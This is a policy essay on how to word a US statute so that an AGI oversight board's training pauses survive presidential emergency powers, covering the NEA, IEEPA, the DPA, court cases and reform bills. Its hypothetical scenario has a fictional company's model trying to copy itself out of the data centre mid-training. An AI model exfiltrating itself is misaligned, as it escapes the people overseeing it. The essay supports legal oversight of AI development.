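# Drafting an AGI oversight statute to withstand emergency override

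## How emergency powers could displace an AI oversight board

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI oversight board is a proposed public body with legal power to inspect, pause or set conditions on the development of the most advanced AI, whether by companies or the state. In the United States, Congress would create the board by statute, and the president would not direct its members. But since the country's founding, Congress has also passed laws that give the president extra powers in a crisis, and some are broad enough that a president might use them to get around the board. Drafters therefore need to word the statute so that the board's decisions still hold when that happens.

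### What the board would do

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, and proposes ways to make that project less dangerous without arguing for or against centralization. One proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts whose decisions an act of Congress would make binding on the project.

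The board would mainly control the training of a large model at a new level of computing power and the use of a finished model for research inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests checkpoints before and after the main training phase, before the project starts using the model internally, and whenever someone wants to give the model more access to systems, data or computing. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board voted for it.

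Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, with more senior approval needed the longer the halt lasts. The president could also order an immediate halt alone. But the final decision to resume a run or extend a pause belongs to the board. An emergency override would undermine this division between the power to start a pause and the power to end or extend one.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints and the Senate confirms its members, of whom there are at most five, with no more than three from one party. Its recommendations do not bind the Energy Department, so her model for binding authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes enforceable rules for reactors. She would confine the AGI board to technical safety and leave strategy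 to others, but she concedes that the line between them is blurry, since fear of falling behind a rival can affect how much risk people will tolerate. A president overriding a pause would very likely cite that fear and argue that the pause was a strategic decision.

US law has no AI oversight board as of December 2026. The executive branch has a "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced in October. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads it and that its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, all of whom work closely with the president or answer to him. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

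Newer bills go further but would not make the regulator independent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would place a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Under an earlier FRONTIER text, summarised in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, July 2026), the Commerce Secretary would personally suspend a developer's work on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Because the secretary serves at the president's pleasure, a president who disliked a suspension could press the secretary to lift it, or appoint one who would, without using an emergency law.

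### How a president declares a national emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) sets the procedure for national emergencies. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) told the Senate that Congress passed the act after a Senate committee discovered that four plainly outdated emergencies were still in force, one dating from the start of the Korean War.

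1. The president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These duties are in the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* chapter.
2. The president names the legal provisions that officials will use. Until that happens they may not use any emergency power, under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order*. The list can appear in the declaration itself or in a later executive order.
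3. Every six months, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The president must also report on what the emergency powers have cost.
4. On its anniversary the emergency lapses, unless the president issues a timely notice continuing it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Applicability of the National Emergencies Act* (2016), walks through this rule along with the others.
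5. The emergency ends early if the president proclaims its end or if Congress enacts a joint resolution, a measure that the president can veto like any bill (the original Act let Congress act without the president's signature, until a 1983 Supreme Court ruling closed that route).

A president can invoke emergency powers with a short document. In a proclamation of a few paragraphs on 14 September 2001, President Bush declared that an emergency had existed since the attacks three days earlier and listed the sections of military and coast guard law he meant to use.

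The Act does not define an emergency. An early draft included a loose definition, but the Senate committee cut it for fear that the wording might give the president new authority. The committee expected the individual emergency statutes to set the criteria instead. Goitein notes that most of them never did, so in practice the president largely decides what counts as an emergency.

Under the NEA, emergency powers stop when the emergency ends, but actions already taken under them stand. That is tolerable for a sanctions order but a more serious problem for an AI oversight board. A training run may take weeks or months, and if a developer finishes a model under an emergency order, no later vote in Congress can undo the training.

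The other rule is that no statute passed after 14 September 1976 supersedes the NEA's provisions on declaring and ending emergencies unless it refers to them and declares that it supersedes them. A board statute that changed how declarations work would therefore have to name the NEA. On a plain reading, a clause that only exempted the board from some other emergency law would not have to, because it would leave the declaration procedure unchanged, though a careful drafter would probably name the NEA anyway.

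### Where the powers are

When a president declares a national emergency, the declaration makes available powers contained in separate federal statutes. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) itself grants no powers, and the Senate committee wrote in 1976 that it had no intention to "enlarge or add to Executive power". A declaration by itself therefore does not allow a president to do anything to an AI developer.

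Goitein counts more than 130 powers that an emergency declaration unlocks. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions with no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself, while the others add their own tests. The law does not require most of these powers to be related to the crisis that unlocked them. In 2017, for example, President Trump used the 2001 terrorism emergency to address a shortage of Air Force pilots.

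A president may not need to declare a new emergency to act on AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make cloud-computing providers check and report their foreign customers. It based that part on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces that link and surveys the laws a government could use on AI companies without new legislation.

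| Law | What it allows | Declared emergency needed? |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | The president can block or regulate transactions that involve a foreign country or national | Yes, over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with a substantial foreign source |
| Defense Production Act (DPA), 1950 | The president can make companies put government contracts first, allocate materials and facilities, and demand information, for national defence | Mostly no |
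| Section 706 of the Communications Act, 1934 | The president can close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves | Yes, or a proclamation of war |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 2018 | The Commerce Department can require a licence to share technology with foreigners, including foreigners inside the United States | No |

The right-hand column matters most because a clause against "emergency powers" written with only declared emergencies in mind will mostly miss the DPA and will miss ECRA entirely. The omission would be serious because on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, as a letter in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) records.

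The main powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) need no emergency declaration, but a declaration removes some of the limits on them. Diamond describes how President Trump's "National Energy Emergency" made it possible to waive the DPA's restrictions on directing investment in domestic industry. The waiver requires only a formally declared national emergency, which arguably leaves a court with no standard to apply.

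It is uncertain how far these laws apply to AI. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and lawyers do not know whether that exemption covers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Section 706 could arguably cover the computers in a data centre because they emit radio waves, but the Institute for Law & AI reports that no president has used the power and doubts that one would use it for AI oversight. The Institute also found no use of the DPA's allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The government did use another DPA power, which lets it put its own contracts first, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but in the traditional way, to get more masks and ventilators made.

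### Four ways around a pause

Suppose the board exists and Calder, a fictional company, is training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Halfway through training, Calder's testers find that the model has tried to copy itself out of the data centre. The board votes four to one to pause training until Calder presents a convincing safety case. Nine days later, intelligence officials tell the president that a rival state is months away from AGI. The president declares a national emergency, publishes the proclamation, names IEEPA and the DPA as its legal basis, and orders Calder to continue.

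The president has followed the NEA's procedure, so whether the order is lawful depends on the two statutes it names. IEEPA is a poor basis for the order. Although the threat is foreign, the run belongs to an American company using its own machines on American soil, so there may be no transaction with a foreign party for the president to regulate. IEEPA also mostly authorizes the president to block activity, and the president wants this run to go ahead.

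The Defense Production Act (DPA) fits better. The government could order the finished model under a contract and require Calder to put that contract ahead of its other work, without relying on the emergency. But priority over other customers does not clearly give Calder permission to break a pause that a different act of Congress authorises. Calder would face two conflicting federal orders. If the board's statute did not address the conflict, a court would have to decide whether Congress meant the DPA's broad wording from 1950 to prevail over a newer and narrower law, and the training run might finish before the court ruled.

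That is the most direct way to displace a board: leave its statute alone and command the developer.

Alternatively, the president could waive the board's requirements, so that a pause no longer applied. Emergency waivers of ordinary law are fairly common. Presidents suspended wage rules for rebuilding work after Hurricanes Andrew and Katrina, and the 2020 COVID-19 proclamation let the health secretary waive parts of Medicare and health-privacy law. In both cases, Congress had already authorized the waivers by statute. A president would need similar authority to waive a pause, and would most likely find it in the board's own statute, if that statute contained a loosely worded exception for emergencies.

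The president could also order the Commerce Secretary or the head of the Super Intelligence Force to decide when Calder resumes. The board would continue to exist and write reports, but its vote would no longer be binding. The bills before Congress in December 2026 would create roughly the same situation, since none of them gives the decision to an independent board.

The last method needs no emergency. A president could leave seats vacant, remove members or withhold the board's funding until it cannot act. How much this achieves depends on whether the statute lets work continue when the board does not act, a drafting choice that is easy to overlook. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, work stops unless a supermajority approves it, so a board with no members would leave Calder unable to proceed, and the president would still need one of the other methods. If the statute instead allowed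 work to continue unless the board objected, a few vacancies would let the run proceed.

If the government runs the project itself, the president can order work to resume by instructing a subordinate, without invoking the DPA or any other emergency power. A clause aimed only at emergency statutes would not cover that instruction, so the board's statute would have to forbid the project's own officials from proceeding without the board's vote.

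### Four positions on the drafting

People who take this problem seriously could reasonably hold any of four positions. Some would exempt the board by name from the emergency laws, so that an order under IEEPA or the DPA could not override its decisions. Others would limit every emergency declaration, because protecting one board leaves the general weakness in the emergency laws. Goitein's proposal, for example, would end a declaration after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A third group accepts that a real emergency might justify lifting a pause, and would have the AI statute set out the only lawful procedure for doing so. Finally, some hold that a statute cannot bind a president in an emergency, or that it should not, because its drafters cannot foresee the crisis in which it would apply.

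## The case for excluding the board from emergency laws by name

To protect the board by name, drafters would write an exclusion clause into the AI statute, stating that a given emergency power does not apply to the board or its decisions. Congress has written such clauses for nearly half a century to keep emergency orders away from subjects such as medicine, films and guns. Their record gives a fair idea of which wording works.

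The best argument for the clause is that it takes away no power that belongs to the president. The Constitution sets up no separate regime for emergencies, as Goitein told the Senate, so presidents rely mainly on powers that Congress has lent them in advance. She compares these standby laws to an advance medical directive, which a patient signs before anyone knows what the illness will be. A directive can also refuse a treatment, and in the same way Congress can use an exclusion clause to decline to lend power over one subject.

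The clause would also make a legal challenge easier for a court to decide. Suppose the president relies on IEEPA to order Calder, the fictional company from the earlier example, to restart its paused training run. The judge would only have to check that the board paused the run and that the order requires Calder to restart it. Without the clause, the judge would have to decide what IEEPA's broad verbs cover, and perhaps whether the emergency is genuine, a question judges are reluctant to examine.

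Excluding the board by name would reduce the need for litigation, which can be slow, as the case over President Trump's tariffs shows. He announced the first tariffs under IEEPA on 1 February 2025. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, with three justices dissenting, that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The lower courts had put their own rulings on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled. IEEPA does not mention tariffs. A line excluding them would have left much less to argue about, and the president's lawyers might have steered him to another law. Calder's lawyers would have to advise the company within hours of an order, so a clause they can apply that day would help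 them more than a good case on appeal.

The closest existing campaign for such exclusions comes from Goitein's organisation, the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, which wants Congress to broaden IEEPA's exception for humanitarian aid. Goitein doubts that her proposed 30-day limit on unapproved declarations would fix IEEPA by itself. The two proposals complement each other, because Congress might well approve an emergency and still not want the president to use it to block food parcels. An earlier advocate of exclusions, the California congressman Howard Berman, gave his name to the 1988 amendment that protects films and publications.

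### What IEEPA's exclusions protect

IEEPA's section on presidential powers lists four things the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly": personal communications that transfer nothing of value, humanitarian donations, informational materials, and ordinary travel. Congress wrote the exclusions for donations and informational materials quite differently.

The donations exclusion covers articles, such as food, clothing and medicine, that the donor intends for relieving human suffering. But it does not apply to the extent that the president determines that the donations would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, are a response to coercion of the donor or recipient, or would endanger American forces in or near combat. The section does not require evidence or anyone else's agreement.

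Presidents make the first of these findings routinely. President Bush made it in his September 2001 order on terrorist financing, and President Obama made it in his April 2015 order on malicious cyber activity. It is now a stock sentence in orders that block property, and it usually appears in the original order, before anyone has tried to donate anything. An exclusion that a president can override with a stock sentence gives very little protection.

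The president cannot override the exclusion for informational materials by making a finding. It bars the president from stopping the import or export of information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The exclusion does not cover exports that certain export-control laws already restrict or acts that the espionage laws forbid. Within those limits it has been effective, and federal judges enforced it against the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

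A board statute should therefore follow the second model and give the president no power to set the exclusion aside by a finding. However, judges had a constitutional reason to take the exclusion for books and films seriously, because both raise First Amendment concerns. A pause on a training run has no such support, so the board's clause would have to rely on its wording alone.

Copying IEEPA's wording would also be a mistake, because its exclusions cover fewer actions than the power they limit. The president may investigate, block, regulate, "direct and compel", nullify, void, prevent or prohibit, but the exclusions mention only regulating and prohibiting. In the tariff case the Supreme Court declined to read "regulate" so broadly that the neighbouring verbs became redundant. Government lawyers could use the same reasoning to argue that an exclusion limited to regulating and prohibiting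 leaves the power to compel untouched. The words "directly or indirectly" partly answer that argument. But a president who wants Calder to restart its run is trying to compel, so the board's clause should expressly cover compelling, as well as waivers and permissions.

IEEPA also protects anyone who complies with an order under the act. Compliance discharges whatever obligation the order concerns, and no court may hold a person liable for acting on the order in good faith. If Calder restarted the run under such an order and the board sued, Calder could invoke that protection. The exclusion might put the order outside IEEPA altogether, but Calder would reply that it had relied on the order in good faith. The DPA contains a similar protection. Unless the board's statute says that an emergency order is no defence to breaking a pause, the exclusion could make the order unlawful without making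 the company liable for following it.

### The trap in the NEA's exempt list

Adding the board's statute to the NEA's existing list of exempt laws would not protect the board from emergency powers, though the list may look like the obvious place for the exclusion. Under the U.S. Code, the NEA's provisions "shall not apply" to the listed laws, most of which concern federal property and contracts.

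Adding a law to the list only exempts that law's own emergency powers from the NEA's procedure. An order to Calder would be issued under IEEPA or the DPA, and the listing would not affect either statute.

Adding the board's statute to the NEA's list of exempt laws could even make things worse. For example, the statute might say that the president may shorten the board's review from 60 days to 10 "during a national emergency", but not mention a declaration. The NEA's procedure would still apply, because it covers every law that confers powers for use in a national emergency unless Congress has exempted that law, as the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016). Once the statute was exempt, that procedure would no longer apply, and the president could cut the review to 10 days without declaring an emergency.

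The list's history supports the same conclusion. Its first entry used to be a section of the Trading with the Enemy Act, the 1917 law that let presidents control transactions in wartime or a declared emergency. Congress removed the entry in 1977, in the same act that created IEEPA. Goitein explains that Congress thought presidents had misused the 1917 law to regulate the domestic economy in peacetime. Removing the law from the exempt list was thus part of an effort to restrain the president.

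The phrase "emergency laws" is itself ambiguous. In 1975 Antonin Scalia, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, testified on the bill that became the NEA. He told Congress that laws like the DPA, which work without a declaration, were emergency statutes only "in a lay sense". The office's reading of the NEA has also shifted. In a 1978 opinion, it applied the NEA to a law that mentioned a national emergency but didn't require a declaration. It took the opposite view in a 1982 footnote, then returned to its first reading in the 2016 opinion. If the board's statute excludes "emergency powers" without naming the laws it means, lawyers who work for the president will be the first to decide what the phrase covers.

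### What "notwithstanding any other provision of law" does

The usual remedy for a conflict between statutes is a notwithstanding clause, which states that a provision applies despite any conflicting law. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993), a rent subsidy dispute between the housing department and private landlords in which the clause was in the landlords' contracts, not a statute. The Court held that such wording clearly shows the drafter's intention to override conflicting provisions, and it noted that the appeals courts generally read the same words in statutes that way.

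Courts do not always read "notwithstanding any other provision of law" literally. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* describes a law that used the phrase in telling the Forest Service to go ahead with timber sales. A court held that it meant any other *environmental* law, so the Forest Service still had to follow federal contracting rules. Other courts have given the phrase its full reach. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it may work better to specify which laws the clause overrides. For the board, that means naming IEEPA and the DPA in the text, because if a court read the phrase as "any other law on technology regulation", the clause would override neither.

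Emergency laws sometimes also say that they apply despite any other law. The foreign disaster-relief law at issue in *Crowley Caribbean Transport Inc v. United States* lets the president send aid despite "any other Act". In *U.S. Agency for International Development--Nonemergency Food Assistance*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the aid agency could lawfully spend less than the $350 million minimum that a law set for non-emergency food aid in 2014, because another provision let the agency meet emergency food needs notwithstanding any other law.

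When two statutes both apply "notwithstanding any other law," the newer one generally takes precedence. The GAO's *State Department—Assistance for Lebanon* (2005) examines a clear example. In September 2002 Congress withheld $10 million in aid to Lebanon, notwithstanding any other law, until the president certified that Lebanese forces had deployed to the border with Israel. Less than five months later, a spending act made funds available for Lebanon, also notwithstanding any other law. The State Department decided to spend the $10 million on wastewater and environmental projects without the certification, and the two leading members of the House International Relations Committee objected.

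Normally a court tries to give effect to both laws, since judges are reluctant to find that Congress has repealed something without saying so. Here that was impossible, so the GAO applied the last-in-time rule, under which the later statute prevails to the extent of the conflict, and sided with the State Department. The committee's leaders argued that Congress had put the phrase into the 2002 law specifically to defeat the spending provision, which was already in draft. The GAO answered that Congress could not override a statute that was not yet law.

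The spending act suspended the 2002 condition rather than repealing it. The suspension lasted as long as that money remained available, until the end of September 2004, and later spending acts repeated it for new money. A board could lose its protection in the same way. A line in an annual spending bill funding a government AGI project "notwithstanding any other provision of law" might, without mentioning the board, suspend the exclusion for a year, which is plenty of time for a training run.

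### One Congress cannot bind the next

To guard against that, drafters can add an express-reference rule, a clause stating that no other law overrides the statute without naming it. Several federal laws have one. The NEA protects its own procedure this way, as the earlier account of declarations mentioned. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits the president's use of troops without congressional approval, goes further. Its text in the U.S. Code bars anyone from inferring authority to send forces into hostilities from any law, past or future, unless that law specifically authorises doing so and states that it is intended to satisfy the Resolution. The tidiest version is in a 1997 law against federal funding of assisted suicide. Its *Relation to other laws* section in the U.S. Code provides that the law supersedes other federal laws, including later ones, except to the extent that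 they "specifically supersede" it.

These rules are weaker than they look, because one Congress cannot bind a later one. The Supreme Court case *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) involved a later law that ignored such a rule. Edward Dorsey sold 5.5 grams of crack cocaine in 2008, when the law required a ten-year minimum sentence for someone with his record. By the time a judge sentenced him, the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 had removed that minimum for so small an amount. But an 1871 statute preserved the old penalties for crimes committed before a new law unless that law "expressly" provided otherwise, and the 2010 act did not.

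The Court applied the new, lighter penalties anyway. It reasoned that a later Congress can repeal the earlier statute, change it or exempt a new law from it, and can do any of these by implication. Quoting a 1955 case, the Court said that Congress needs no "magical passwords" to do so.

Scalia had put the point more bluntly in the Supreme Court's *Lockhart v. United States* (2005). The government was withholding part of a man's Social Security payments to recover old student loans. The Social Security Act protects benefits with an express-reference rule, but a later debt-collection law did name the protected section, so the Court ruled for the government without needing to test the rule. Scalia wrote separately to reject such rules in principle. He argued that if the plain import of a later statute conflicts with an earlier one, the later statute governs, whether or not it contains the reference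 that the earlier Congress demanded.

Still, *Dorsey* leaves an express-reference rule some force. The Court treated the 1871 statute as an important background principle and said that judges must assure themselves that ordinary signs of meaning point clearly towards a change before they find one. The Court relied on six such considerations. A vague line in a spending bill would be unlikely to meet that standard, but a line that plainly ordered a paused run to continue would meet it easily. The rule is worth including because it makes an accidental repeal less likely, but Congress could still override it deliberately.

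More importantly, this clause is meant to guard against a president, whose orders are not later statutes. Dorsey's argument does not help a president acting under existing laws. A board statute passed now would be newer than IEEPA, the DPA and ECRA, so the last-in-time rule would favour the board in a clear conflict.

The board's supporters would still have to read every DPA bill, because Congress renews the DPA periodically and might do so after passing the board's statute. A renewal that only extended the expiry date should not matter, because courts are reluctant to find an implied repeal. But a renewal that added new powers over computing, with its own notwithstanding clause, could matter a great deal.

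### Exclusions in disaster law and abroad

Congress took a different approach to the same problem after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when police in New Orleans confiscated residents' guns. The next year, it added a section to the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law (42 U.S.C. 5207). The section forbids federal officers, and anyone working under them or receiving federal funds, to seize lawfully held firearms while supporting disaster relief. The main exception lets rescuers require people to hand over a gun temporarily before boarding a rescue or evacuation vehicle. A person whose gun an officer takes can sue to get it back and recover legal fees.

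IEEPA's exclusions limit only the powers granted by IEEPA, so they have no effect on any other statute. The firearms section is useful because it forbids people to do certain things, whichever law they claim to be acting under. A board clause built the same way would forbid any official to order a paused run to continue and forbid the developer to continue it. A government lawyer who found an unlisted power would then gain much less from it.

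Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. Under section 23, the regulations may not conscript people, ban strikes, or amend either the Human Rights Act or the part of the 2004 Act that contains the emergency powers. Without that last limit, ministers could use a regulation to remove the others. An AI statute that gives the president any emergency role needs the same protection, so that nobody can use the emergency provision to rewrite the exclusion.

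Article 115g of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, comes closest to the board's situation because it protects an institution. Even in a state of defence, when the country is under armed attack or faces one imminently, nobody may impair the status or work of the Federal Constitutional Court or its judges. A small emergency parliament can take over from the normal one in such a crisis, but it may change the law governing the court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary to keep the court working.

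Article 115g protects the court's ability to function as well as its rulings. An American clause that protected only the board's decisions would not help if an emergency order reassigned the board's staff or shut its offices. The German rule is part of a constitution, so an ordinary majority cannot repeal it, and a statute could not copy that protection. The rule is also untested, because Germany has never declared a state of defence.

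### Whether a list of named laws goes out of date

Critics object that a list covers only the laws its drafters thought of, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Emergency powers cover "almost every imaginable subject area", according to the Brennan Center for Justice, from public health and farming to criminal law. Past use is a poor guide to which powers matter because, by Goitein's count, presidents have never used nearly 70 per cent of those that a national emergency declaration makes available. Congress also keeps adding new ones.

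Some of IEEPA's own exclusions have become outdated. The 1988 text protected publications, films, phonograph records, microfilm and tapes, among other things. Six years later Congress had to widen it, adding compact disks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds and making clear that the list only gave examples. The limits of the same exclusion depend on two sections of an older export-control law, both of which Congress repealed in 2018 without correcting the reference. The replacement law's transition provisions in the U.S. Code kept existing export rules and licences in force, but it is now harder to tell which exports fall outside the exclusion.

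A list of exemptions can last if someone maintains it. Congress has amended the NEA's exempt list five times, most recently in 2021, when it replaced all five entries. But this upkeep is dull and technical, and it happens when congressional staff notice the need, so the board's supporters should not rely on anyone noticing in time.

The better answer is to name the laws that matter most today and then describe the forbidden result in terms that do not depend on the list. A clause along these lines would do it:

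> No power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act, the Export Control Reform Act, section 706 of the Communications Act, or any other law, whether or not that law requires a declared emergency, authorizes any person to order, permit or carry out work that the Board has paused, to waive or suspend a decision of the Board, or to withhold from the Board information that it may lawfully demand. An order to do any of these things is not a defense. No other law, whenever enacted, limits this section unless it refers to this section by number.

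Specific laws are named because courts tend to read "any other law" narrowly. The words about a declared emergency close the gap that Scalia's testimony exposed, and "order, permit or carry out" covers the verbs that IEEPA's exclusions omit. ECRA is named mainly because of the reference to information, since an official could use ECRA's licensing rules to stop a foreign engineer on the board's staff from examining a model.

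A new emergency law, passed ten years later by a Congress that had forgotten the board, would still be a problem. The clause would not name the new law, which would also be the newer statute, so the board would have to rely on the clause's general words and the express-reference rule. Under *Dorsey* that is a respectable argument, particularly if the new law does not mention AI. But the board would probably lose if the new law gave the president power over "computing facilities" notwithstanding any other provision of law.

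## The case for limiting all emergency declarations

A broader reform would end every national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. Its main advantage is that it would also limit emergency laws passed years later, which an exclusion clause might not cover, as long as those laws need a declaration to take effect. The AI statute would not have to mention emergencies, and courts, newspapers and state governments would get the same protection as the board.

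Because the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency, opponents now need two-thirds of both houses to end one. Congress had never reached that threshold when the ACLU of Tennessee argued for reform in 2019. Under the reform, the president would need a majority in each house to keep an emergency going.

The change matters most when a majority of Congress objects to an emergency but lacks the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gives an example in its report on the *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), a Senate reform bill. In 2019, both houses passed a resolution to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed it. Under an approval rule, he would have needed majority support in both houses to continue the emergency, and it would have lapsed.

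Limiting all emergency declarations has supporters in both parties. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced the main House bill on 20 August 2026. In *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026), Cohen objects that an emergency from the Carter administration is still in effect. That emergency dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The Office of Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican behind the REPUBLIC Act, stresses that a president could still act immediately in a real emergency, because Congress would vote afterwards. This is the reform's main weakness for an AI board, since a president could act against the board before the vote.

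### What the ARTICLE ONE Act would change

Like the NEA, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) does not define an emergency. A declaration would end after 30 calendar days unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. If an attack or another disaster physically prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next met.

The limit applies to each power as well as to the declaration. Congress would approve the emergency together with the president's list of laws to use, and members could strike laws from that list. Congress could therefore approve an emergency over a rival state's AI programme but refuse the president an emergency power over American companies. Because the resolution may contain only the approval and the list, Congress would need a separate law to approve a power on condition that the board's pauses remain in force.

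To make sure a vote happens, the bill takes the resolution away from any committee that has not acted within ten days. The Senate could spend at most four hours debating whether to take up the resolution and at most ten debating the resolution itself, which rules out a filibuster. The House would have two hours. These limits are rules of each house, and the bill recognizes that either house may change its own rules at any time.

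An approved emergency would last a year. To renew it, the president would have to publish an order and Congress would have to approve it again. Today the president only has to issue a notice. The president would also have to report the reasons for the emergency, its likely length and cost, and the planned actions with their legal basis, followed by a status report every six months. Those reports would go to House leaders and two committees, and drafters of a board statute might want to send them to the board too.

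If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of the term. The bill does not define the phrase. A president who lost a vote over a rival's progress towards AGI could point to a fresh intelligence estimate and call the circumstances new.

When an emergency ended, the powers would stop, unspent money would return to its original purpose, and contracts made under emergency authority would terminate. If the government had used such a contract to order the finished model from Calder, the contract would end on day 30, but Calder would still have whatever it had trained by then.

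The board would benefit a good deal from a clause stating that a resolution of approval does not grant or modify any emergency power. Without it, government lawyers could invoke the last-in-time rule and argue that by approving the use of a particular law, Congress had also approved using that law against the board.

### Sanctions and the IEEPA exemption

The 2026 bill keeps the old rules for any emergency in which the president uses only IEEPA. If the president names IEEPA along with another emergency law, the new rules apply to the whole emergency.

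The IEEPA exemption is large. In 2024 the Senate committee counted 43 emergencies in effect, 40 of which involved IEEPA sanctions. The other three concerned Cuban vessels, the September 11 attacks and Russian-affiliated vessels. A reform that exempted IEEPA might therefore have required Congress to vote on as few as three of the emergencies then in force. President Trump has since declared others outside IEEPA, including his energy emergency.

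Reformers cite the total number of emergencies in effect as evidence that emergencies pile up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (2019) put the total at 34 in October 2019. Both totals come from the Brennan Center, which lists declarations made under the NEA. They count only emergencies still in effect, so they leave out any that began and ended between the two dates. They also leave out new orders issued under old emergencies, such as the 2023 cloud-computing rules. The Senate committee conceded that most past uses of these powers had been relatively uncontroversial.

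The exemption addresses a serious objection. Sanctions put pressure on a foreign government partly because it expects them to last, and a yearly expiry date would give it a reason to wait. Renewals would also take up 560 hours of Senate time a year if the Senate used its full 14 hours on each of 40 sanctions emergencies.

Some reformers have accepted those drawbacks. The U.S. Senate's 2021 and 2023 versions of the *ARTICLE ONE Act* both covered IEEPA. So did the National Security Powers Act, a broader bill that borrowed from ARTICLE ONE, according to The Nation's *New Legislation Could Limit the President’s Control of Foreign Policy*. Supporters of these bills can reply that popular sanctions would pass easily and be taken more seriously abroad with Congress's backing.

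| Bill | Does it cover IEEPA emergencies? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| ARTICLE ONE Act, Senate, 2019 | No | A committee approved it |
| ARTICLE ONE Act, Senate, 2021 | Yes | Referred to committee |
| ARTICLE ONE Act, Senate, 2023 | Yes | Referred to committee |
| REPUBLIC Act, Senate, 2024 | Yes at first; after amendment, not if the president uses IEEPA alone | A committee approved it, 13 to 1 |
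| ARTICLE ONE Act, House, 2026 | Not if the president uses IEEPA alone | Introduced |

Both Senate texts that cleared committee exempted sanctions, which suggests that wider support depends on the exemption. The two texts differed in smaller ways. The 2021 version had only Republican sponsors and did not stop a president from declaring the same emergency again, while the 2023 version had sponsors from both parties and barred such repeat declarations.

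The exemption leaves an AI board exposed in two ways. First, the president could make two declarations over the same events, one naming only IEEPA and the other naming the remaining laws, so that the IEEPA powers never needed a vote. Second, the bar on declaring an emergency again covers only emergencies declared under the bill's new rules. On a plain reading, a president who lost a vote on an emergency that combined IEEPA with another law could declare it again under IEEPA alone.

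A narrower exemption would close both gaps. The bill could exempt only sanctions, meaning orders that block the property or trade of foreign targets, and leave every other use of IEEPA subject to the 30-day limit. The argument for long-running emergencies is about sanctions and doesn't justify exempting an order to an American developer.

### The REPUBLIC Act, before and after committee

Paul's bill also removes powers outright. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024) required Congress to renew an emergency every 90 days and ended all emergencies after five years. It also banned any use of IEEPA against a "United States person", including anyone in the country and any company organised under American law. Under that ban, IEEPA could not have been used against Calder, and the board would not have needed an exclusion clause.

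The U.S. Senate committee replaced the ban with procedural rights. Under the text it reported, an American target of an IEEPA order would get notice, the record behind the decision, a hearing within 90 days of requesting a review, and a written decision within another 90 days. Only then could the target go to court, where a judge would consider the case afresh and could block the order. The process before court could take six months, which is too slow for a training run. The rights would also belong to Calder rather than the board, and Calder would have no reason to use them if it wanted to resume its run.

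The bill would repeal most of the president's emergency control over communications. Both versions strike subsections (c) to (g) of section 706 of the Communications Act, which cover wire networks as well as radio. Two wartime subsections would remain. The committee considered the repealed powers dangerous to free speech and outdated, since they were last used in the First World War. The repeal would also end the argument that section 706 covers data centres, whereas limiting declarations to 30 days would leave it open.

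### Why none of these bills has become law

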